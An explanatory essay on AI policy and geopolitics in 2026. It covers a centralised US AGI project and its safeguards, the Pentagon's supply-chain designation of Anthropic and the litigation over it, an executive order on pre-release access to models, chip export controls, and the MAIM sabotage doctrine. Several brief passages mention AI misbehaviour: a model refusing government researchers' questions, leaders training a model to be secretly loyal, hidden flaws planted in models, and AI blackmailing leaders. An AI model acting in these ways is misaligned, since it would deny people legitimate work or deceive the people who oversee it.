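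A good reply to the argument about secrecy is that AI companies already hide their best methods from each other, and several of them may be paying to discover the same thing. If they merged, their researchers could compare results and stop repeating each other's failures. The project would share less with the outside world, but its researchers might share more with each other than they do now, unless security officers strictly limited what each team could see.

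These effects could easily outweigh the pooled compute, because pooling increases compute once, while slower research reduces progress every year. Suppose that better methods normally make each unit of compute three times as productive every year. If centralisation halved the pace of improvement, methods would improve by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. A project that began with 4.5 times the compute its largest competitor would have had without centralisation would then lose that advantage in less than three years. If methods still improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, the advantage would last about eight years. A short project to build a system that is nearly within reach is therefore more likely to save time than a long one that still needs many discoveries.

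### Would one project race less?

A single Western project would have no Western competitors, so its managers would be under less pressure to hurry. The difference could be large if commercial competition causes most of the haste at American laboratories, as the events of 2026 suggest. The project might take longer to reach superintelligence because its managers could take more care, and many people who favour centralisation would consider that a success.

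Forethought thinks merging companies into one project would reduce racing less than it seems. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's models and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on China is harder to predict. A faster American project could increase the US lead, which might give it more time for safety. But China might respond by pooling its computers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. Forethought also points out that a government that created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop, even with a large lead.

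The security argument has a similar weakness. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the US frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). If so, every American advance also helps China, and better security would protect the lead even if it slowed the work. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world. The government could instead help several companies protect their models, which would keep most of the benefits of competition.

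### Safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards, based partly on interviews with experts, to make a centralised US AGI project less dangerous if one goes ahead. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

She starts with reporting, because the technical staff would be the first to notice a dangerous ability. They would report to the leadership regularly, after every set increase in effective compute (which counts better methods as well as more chips), and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an alert system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through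 a representative.

Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would approve the training of new models and any expansion of what existing ones could do. Internal auditors would check how managers handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

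Two more safeguards deal with other countries. One group would follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as the theft of a model or a threat of attack, and another would develop ways to verify a future agreement to limit AI. The seventh safeguard is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. The board would set firm limits on how far AI systems could take over the project's research, with closer supervision as the systems sped up the work.

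These measures would take time. In the scale-up that Berg and Ho imagined, training compute would double about every three months. If staff had to test a model and report after every doubling, they would be doing so almost continuously. A government in a hurry would be tempted to raise the threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if evidence shows it can't do so safely.

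### Who would control it?

Even a safe AGI would give enormous power to whoever ran the only project. Forethought therefore guesses, with little confidence, that centralisation would do more harm than good. With several companies, experts at one can notice when another is hiding something, and each has to sell good models to the public to keep its customers. A single project could keep its best model for itself. Its leaders might also train the model to be secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders would have the skill to find out.

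In the extreme case, the project's leaders could use the model to seize permanent control of the United States. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether an intelligence explosion could be so large that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. This would require the explosion to happen and competitors to stay far behind, and neither is certain.

Aschenbrenner instead fears that the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. He thinks the state is safer because courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* similarly points out that voters choose the president who can launch nuclear weapons, and Congress can impeach that president, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. However, it recommends only that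 the government regulate the companies. Adam Thierer opposes government control altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution has produced calls for it.

Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that the usual restraints would still work. Officers can restrain a government by refusing illegal orders because it needs people to carry them out. A government with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer people, so refusals would matter less. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and limiting what the project itself may do. But these limits would be government policy, so the people in charge could change them later, and a project with no competitors would not lose customers as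 a result.

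## How can military involvement slow or limit frontier AI?

Armed forces can slow AI in several ways, but most of these delay its use by soldiers or customers and don't stop laboratories from building new models. The best-known case of 2026 is the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The company lost its military work and perhaps a good deal of other business, yet its revenue still grew several times over. Limits on chip exports slow development more because they reduce what a laboratory can train, and the United States has aimed them mainly at China.

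### Anthropic's two exceptions

By January 2026, US forces were using Claude in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article based on Reuters and Al Jazeera, says they reportedly used it in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that month. Also in January, as part of his "AI-first" strategy, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. Such a clause lets the US military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own rules forbid it.

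Anthropic insisted that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In February, Hegseth asked the company to drop both restrictions, and it refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation bars a supplier's products from defence work, and the government normally reserves it for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

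Amodei defended the exceptions in a public statement in February, arguing that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. The work analysts had to do to go through such records by hand used to protect most people. An AI system could profile everyone in a city, possibly without breaking any law.

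He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought frontier models made too many mistakes to choose targets alone, and would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. But he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence, and he offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. It still rejected the exceptions because it did not think a supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. This is a reasonable position. Congress and the courts can hold Hegseth to account, at least in principle, whereas nobody elects Amodei. Contract terms also produce unclear cases. Suppose jamming cuts a drone off from its operator seconds before it reaches its target, and the drone could finish the attack alone. With Anthropic's exception in force, officers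 might need a company's lawyers to tell them whether the drone then counts as a fully autonomous weapon.

The two sides also describe the refusal differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Such terms would cover much of what armed forces do, and far more than the two exceptions. Michael may have meant Anthropic's ordinary terms, which would apply to a missile maker that bought Claude like any other business.

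The Pentagon's case for the punishment is weaker, because a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and the Pentagon quickly did. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, though it said its contract also barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The agreements with seven companies followed in May. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic. The Pentagon also promised never again to depend on one AI provider.

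Hegseth could have stopped there, but the designation also let the Pentagon forbid other companies from using Claude in their work for it. An aircraft manufacturer whose engineers write flight software with Claude might have to find another tool, even though neither of Anthropic's exceptions concerns flight software.

### The court rulings

Hegseth had issued designations under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. It won in San Francisco in August but lost in Washington in September. The ban stayed in place because the second designation still stood.

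The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a sensitive defence system. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements. She found that the supply chain risk designation came from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Lin permanently blocked that designation.

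The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the case depended largely on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the phrase must mean something hostile, like the other acts listed. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, and found "ample support" for Hegseth's decision.

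The evidence was fairly modest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's copy of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

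The fear that a model will refuse a request in battle is reasonable, because a commander cannot renegotiate a contract during a missile attack and training can make a model refuse things its maker never thought about. But every frontier laboratory trains its models to refuse some requests and updates them. If that makes a supplier dangerous, OpenAI and Google are dangerous too, and the only difference is that they signed the clause. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which advises government contractors, asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

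The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic would not accept a contract term, not because of what it said in public. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from the same events. The law requires the government to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond first, and Hegseth had not properly done so. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority considered this a harmless error. The majority cited urgency, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The US military used Claude to support that war, which makes it harder to believe that the model was too dangerous to keep for a few more weeks, although an army may continue to use a tool it distrusts until it has a replacement.

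Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the second law much as Anthropic did. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

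Until it does, the Pentagon can tell contractors to remove Claude from their defence work, but contractors don't have to do so until a contracting officer instructs them in writing. The ban also doesn't clearly cover a contractor's payroll or other business unconnected with a government contract. The Pentagon had given itself until 30 September to end all its own dealings with Anthropic. But when asked in November whether the department was using Claude at all, Michael said only that it was not doing so for "war activities" or for its supply chain.

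### Anthropic's revenue before and after the break

After Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, its revenue grew by much more than the military contract could have added. The table gives its annual revenue run rate. The figures up to May are from Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and the later ones are from Sacra, an investor-data company. The last figure is Sacra's own estimate.

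| Date | Run rate ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 |
| February 2026 (break with the Pentagon) | 14 |
| March 2026 (designation) | 19 |
| April 2026 | 30 |
| May 2026 | 47 |
| July 2026 | 65 |
| October 2026 | 80 |

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or 0.7% of the company's February run rate. The run rate rose by 50 times that amount between February and March. Anthropic said in its prospectus that contracts with all government agencies brought in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the stock market, about 400 times the Pentagon contract's maximum total value.

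These numbers show that Anthropic did not need military customers to pay for its research. The designation may still have done damage, since nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without it. Demand for AI that writes software was booming, and Anthropic credited its growth partly to its coding product, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The dispute may also have won it some customers who liked its position.

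Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. A company seeking urgent help from a judge has an incentive to estimate high, and no court has verified the figure, but a loss that large is possible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers spending at least $100,000 a year, including more than half of the Fortune 500. Many companies of that size do some work for the Pentagon, and a cautious one might avoid Claude altogether rather than track how each employee uses it. A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the average annual value of the military contract, but only about 6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

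Anthropic's revenue growth later slowed, from about 144% between the first and second quarters to about 47% between the second and third. The designation is an unlikely cause, since it was in force throughout the second and third quarters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic models that customers disliked and strong competition from OpenAI.

Anthropic is also unusually able to withstand this kind of treatment. A small drone software company with only one customer could not survive it. The threat alone may make such a company accept any clause the Pentagon wants, and it may also influence laboratories that have not yet been in a dispute. That would change the terms on which the military gets AI without slowing the technology.

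### Delays that affect only the military

Most of the Pentagon's own procedures delay the military's use of AI that a laboratory has already built. Before software can run on a military network, an official must formally accept the security risk, a step known as accreditation or authorisation to operate. On a secret network, the supplier must also install the model on computers cut off from the public internet and find staff with security clearances to maintain it. GPT-4 took 18 months to reach Microsoft's top-secret cloud because of such requirements.

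If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, a model that reaches the military 18 months late has to compete with models trained on eight times as much compute. If the Pentagon met Hegseth's target of 30 days, the difference would be only about 12%. Such delays might matter in combat, but they would not affect the laboratory's research.

Operational testing takes even longer when the Pentagon does it properly. Testers try a system in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it, and US law requires this before a major weapon goes into full production. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure. If each use takes an hour on a training range, that is 125 days of round-the-clock work. A laboratory that delivered a new version every 30 days would have replaced the model four times by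 then, and retraining can change how a model behaves. Testers can save time by using simulations or repeating only some of the tests, but they then know less about the version that troops will use.

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. The cut should get AI to soldiers sooner but make it somewhat less reliable. It doesn't affect when laboratories finish their next models.

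Staff at a technology company can also refuse to help with military work. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, and Google was one of the suppliers. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew its contract after it expired in 2019, and promised not to build AI for weapons.

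The protest changed Google's behaviour for several years, but it didn't stop Maven or slow Google's research. Other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the Maven Smart System. Four months after announcing that it would leave Maven, Google published BERT, one of the most influential language models of its time. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons, and by the end of that year its Gemini models were the first on GenAI.mil.

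A protest could slow research if enough people quit a laboratory that had trouble replacing them. But they would most likely join a competitor and continue the same research there. Staff have the most bargaining power when only one company can do the work. The Pentagon now has several suppliers of frontier models, so staff at any one of them can achieve less than Google's staff could in 2018.

### Executive Order 14409

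The US government can also ask to see a model before other people get it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives part of this job to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks.

Officials had 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. After consulting other agencies, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The model's developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose these partners together. The partners might include a bank or a power company that wants to fix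 its systems before criminals get a similar model.

The order asks for 30 days of access to a model before trusted partners get it, so the public could wait longer if the partners also had a head start. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release, which is a common misreading. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House abandoned it after the industry complained. The final version is voluntary and explicitly gives no agency the power to require a licence.

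The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing AI experiments but poor at hacking would not qualify, though in practice both depend on writing good software. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. The NSA benefits from 30 days of access even if it never asks for a change to the model.

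There is no good public evidence that the order has delayed a release. OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back work in 2026, but they attributed this to their own failures to control their models. A developer can avoid any delay from the order by letting officials examine a model while the company finishes its own tests. If the government has asked a company to wait, the request may have been kept secret.

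Even a month's wait before each release would not add up over time. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every three months and then holds each one back for a month. Its customers are still only a month behind at the end of the year, because the laboratory starts on the next model without waiting. If it had to wait a month before starting each training run, it would finish a model every four months, or three a year instead of four.

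Restricting access also leaves the model with the laboratory's own staff, who are the people most able to use it for AI research. If an intelligence explosion began inside a laboratory, delaying public release would do little to stop it. The delay might speed it up slightly, because chips not serving customers could be used for experiments. Over a longer period, the lost sales would probably outweigh that gain.

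The government has stronger powers than the order suggests. In June, within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched them off for all its customers, including Americans. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses might not have been enough. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

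This limited access much more severely than anything in Executive Order 14409, but it did not forbid Anthropic to train another model. It could have slowed research if it had also denied the company's foreign employees access to the models. After June 2026, developers may also find it hard to see the government's next request as voluntary.

### Classification and chip exports

Classification could slow research even without a secret state project. US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, even a private citizen. No such law exists for AI. If one covered methods for training large models, researchers could not publish a better method or take it to another company. Frontier AI laboratories already keep their best methods to themselves, so the law would mostly hurt universities, small companies and developers who release their models openly.

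The US government has tried to keep civilian computer science secret before. In 1978 it imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had invented an encryption device. Academics protested, and the government withdrew the order within months. AI would be harder to keep secret because far more people work on it, many of them outside the US.

Chip export controls limit the building of frontier models more effectively than a ban on using a finished model, because they reduce the number of experiments a laboratory can run and the size of the models it can train. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its reasons were largely military, including the use of AI to speed up decisions in war. A year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had designed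 to fall just below the first limits. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The controls probably slow Chinese laboratories by less than the share of chips they lose. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example for military budgets, halving a laboratory's compute slows its progress by 29%. Chinese companies have also bought chips before bans took effect, rented computers in other countries and bought smuggled chips. They have more reason than American companies to find methods that need less compute, and those methods spread when they publish them. The controls also give Chinese chip makers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The US government has loosened its rules several times, so the effect of a strict ban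 is hard to judge.

The controls' effect on the pace of AI worldwide is less clear. While chips are scarce, a chip that China is not allowed to buy goes to someone else, quite possibly an American laboratory with more experience of training large models. In that case the controls slow China and speed up the United States, so they would affect who reached superintelligence first more than how soon anyone reached it.

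The United States has never put a similar limit on its own laboratories. It came closest in 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used, and to share the results of safety tests. Developers did not need permission for these runs. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

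## Would a lead in AI be decisive, and would rivals attack to prevent it?

A lead in AI would bring better weapons and a stronger economy, but it probably wouldn't let a country disarm a rival that hides its nuclear weapons well. The rival's leaders might still fear that it would, and states have gone to war before to stop an enemy from becoming too strong. A rival trying to prevent a lead in AI would most likely use covert sabotage. Open strikes on a nuclear power's data centres would be far more dangerous, and threats to carry them out are hard to believe.

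### How a few months could become a decisive lead

Some strategists expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage over all the others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine. In their account, the leading state first automates AI research, which widens its lead. It then has its AI systems design weapons and run the factories that make them. Eventually it can destroy its rivals' defences while suffering little harm itself, and it uses that power to shut down their AI projects.

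How much more capable a lead in time makes a country's AI depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's best AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If an intelligence explosion shortens the doubling time to a month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable. This helps to explain why Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. The calculation assumes that the follower has as many chips as the leader, which understates the gap, and that it never steals the leader's methods, which overstates it.

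Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against countries with nuclear weapons. He suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Others who share his view expect AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to disable an enemy's launch systems by hacking them.

### Fearon's objections

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the United States can't safely invade North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of the US population. To change this, AI would have to let its owner destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly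 all of them in flight.

To complete the first task, the attacker has to find all the weapons and then destroy them at almost the same moment. Suppose the defender has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would get all 110 only about a third of the time. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to about 90%, leaving about a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survives to hit back.

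These calculations treat each target separately, but a single breakthrough, such as a sensor that could see through the ocean, might expose many at once. However, as Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real enemy, so no leader would know whether the figure was 99% or 99.9%. The defender can also lower the figure with decoys. Fearon's co-author Andrew Lim suggests that if the oceans did become transparent, the nuclear powers could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

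Missile defence is harder still, because an enemy can get around it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a nuclear bomb can be delivered without a missile. Fearon asks why a state couldn't smuggle small nuclear devices into a country as gangs smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia and used them against airfields. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

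A state can protect its nuclear launch systems from hackers by disconnecting them from outside networks and sending orders with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to bomb them. Fearon is less sure about conventional war. A country whose AI removed every intruder from its own networks while crippling the enemy's could gain a great deal, at least at first, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

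Faster weapons research helps only once somebody has built the weapons. Even a brilliant drone swarm design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might shorten the delay in building weapons, but people would have to build the first ones in the ordinary way. Meanwhile, rivals could steal the designs, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, replies that even if China stole a model, it might have too few chips to compete.

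Fearon makes a good case that AI would not quickly cancel nuclear deterrence, but slow production affects defenders too. A country that needed a new class of submarine might wait ten years for it, while better software for finding its existing submarines could arrive in months. Some quicker remedies are frightening, such as hiding bombs in an enemy's cities, which might preserve deterrence but could lead to an accidental detonation. Fearon accepts that a scramble to preserve deterrence would be expensive and dangerous.

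His argument also hardly applies to a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. He thinks better targeting could matter even between nuclear powers in a fight over limited territory, for example by helping China disable US forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He complains that no policy makes sense if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but this is a reason to worry about superintelligence in general. It doesn't show that the state that builds a superintelligence would control it or could use it against China.

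### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND treat a sudden superweapon as one danger among several. Mitre presented their list to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). AGI might:

1. give the first country that has it a decisive "wonder weapon";
2. change the balance of power more broadly, for example through economic growth;
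3. help people with no expertise to make weapons of mass destruction;
4. produce AI systems that act for themselves and threaten global security;
5. make relations between states less stable.

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. He advised planning for such events before it is clear when or whether they will happen. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, describes the threshold for AGI as unknown and "potentially unknowable", so a government that waits for somebody to cross it before planning may start too late.

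Planning for one problem at a time could also backfire. In a talk on the same five problems, hosted by the defence research company NSI, Mitre warned that progress on one can make another worse (NSI, 2025). For instance, a government that raced to get the wonder weapon first would frighten its rivals. If it published its best models to reassure them, terrorists could use those models too.

Fearon thinks the first two problems are too unlikely to justify an arms race or an attack on anyone's AI projects. He would put more effort into the third, because the United States and China both have reason to keep biological weapons away from terrorists.

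### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the first problem is serious enough that states will sabotage each other's AI projects, and they want to make the sabotage as orderly as possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they named the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

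Their reasoning begins with the dominance doctrine. If one state alone had superintelligence, it might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and those rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully. The most plausible way to reach that position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. This could turn a small lead into an enormous one, or leave nobody in control of the result. Either outcome would threaten other states, so they would try to stop the recursion.

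Rivals would also have the means to try to prevent such a lead. Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few companies and countries that a powerful state could cut off. A government that understood these weaknesses would expect any bid for sole control of superintelligence to fail, and might decide not to make one. The threat is not aimed at ordinary AI products.

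The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead act first, before its rival's project succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

A state would begin with espionage to find out how far its rival had got. If it became alarmed, it would start with limited sabotage and go further only if the rival carried on. Delaney, who drew partly on *Superintelligence Strategy*, lists these steps in order of severity:

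- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
- deniable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables;
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid;
- nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the country.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff could stay stable only if each side had a fair idea of what would provoke the other and knew enough about the other's projects to avoid attacking by mistake. Both would also have to leave their data centres somewhat vulnerable, since a state that suddenly fortified its own would appear to be preparing a bid for superintelligence. Later, the two sides might agree to inspections.

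According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work would build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. It would also give up the highest level of cybersecurity. But security weak enough to let China sabotage a laboratory would also let China steal from it.

### Would the threat work?

Delaney and Peter Wildeford had earlier criticised MAIM. Delaney now divides it into three claims about a race the United States is leading, and gives each a rough probability, assuming the claims before it are true.

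| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay US AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

The product of these is about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second claim already includes that delay, so his numbers put its chance at 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. All three figures are guesses, and if the delay happens but the United States does not back down, the two countries could be at war.

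Another critic, David Abecassis, doubts that rivals would see an intelligence explosion in time, because it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. Ord's work on how long each round of improvement takes supports them, since training a large model still takes months. But as Delaney notes, the Chinese government might be taken by surprise if its advisers' doubts about current methods led it to watch the wrong thing.

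A slow intelligence explosion would give rivals more time but no obvious moment to act. If AI did a third of a laboratory's research one year and half the next, China would have no clear point at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think threats can work without a precise limit. US generals have never said exactly how severe a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas China might never be sure that AI research had become fully automatic.

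Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that the threat may give a state no reason to stop. If the state continues and a rival wrecks its project, it is no worse off than if it had given the project up, and it might succeed, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to stop would prove its intentions to everyone else.

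They could say more about why the threat should apply mainly to intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated. A state that gave up only this research could keep its data centres and go on selling AI. If it refused and a rival bombed the data centres, it would lose that business too. The state would therefore lose less by stopping than by being attacked, but only if the rival could tell automated research from commercial work and kept its promise to leave the commercial work alone.

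Sabotage also might not do enough damage. A cyberattack that ruined one training run might set a laboratory back by weeks. Delaney thinks the United States could continue training in fortified underground sites or spread the work over many places, though this would take time and money. The attacker might gain more by planting hidden flaws in a model, or merely claiming to have done so, because US commanders would then hesitate to trust it with anything important.

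Missile strikes could do far more damage, but it is hard to believe that China or the United States would launch them against the other. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND among those with doubts. Mueller adds in his chapter of the RAND collection that America's AI industry is so large and spread out that a few small strikes would not cripple it. Attacks small enough to hide carry less risk of retaliation but also tend to achieve less, so MAIM is most believable when it relies on the least effective attacks.

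A frightened government might attack anyway, as Japan did in 1941, when its leaders thought their position would worsen with time. Mueller and his co-authors also point out that a threat to retaliate in kind would not deter a state that was losing the AI race, because it would gladly sacrifice its own programme to destroy a better one. The risk would be greater in a war over Taiwan, when data centres might become ordinary targets.

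China could also decide not to attack. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies build AGI first, steal what it could and try to put the technology to better use. Mueller also cites Burdette and Demelash on the possibility that a leading country would attack a follower to protect its position.

Hendrycks and Khoja say many of these objections apply to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if the practice had no name, so it would be better to agree on some limits. That is a fair answer to critics who prefer an unrestrained race. But Rehman and his co-authors call the threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that trying to dominate the world with superintelligence is itself the aggression, and could count as an act of war. This reply is less satisfactory, because a government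 that accepted it would find it easier to justify an early attack based on bad intelligence.

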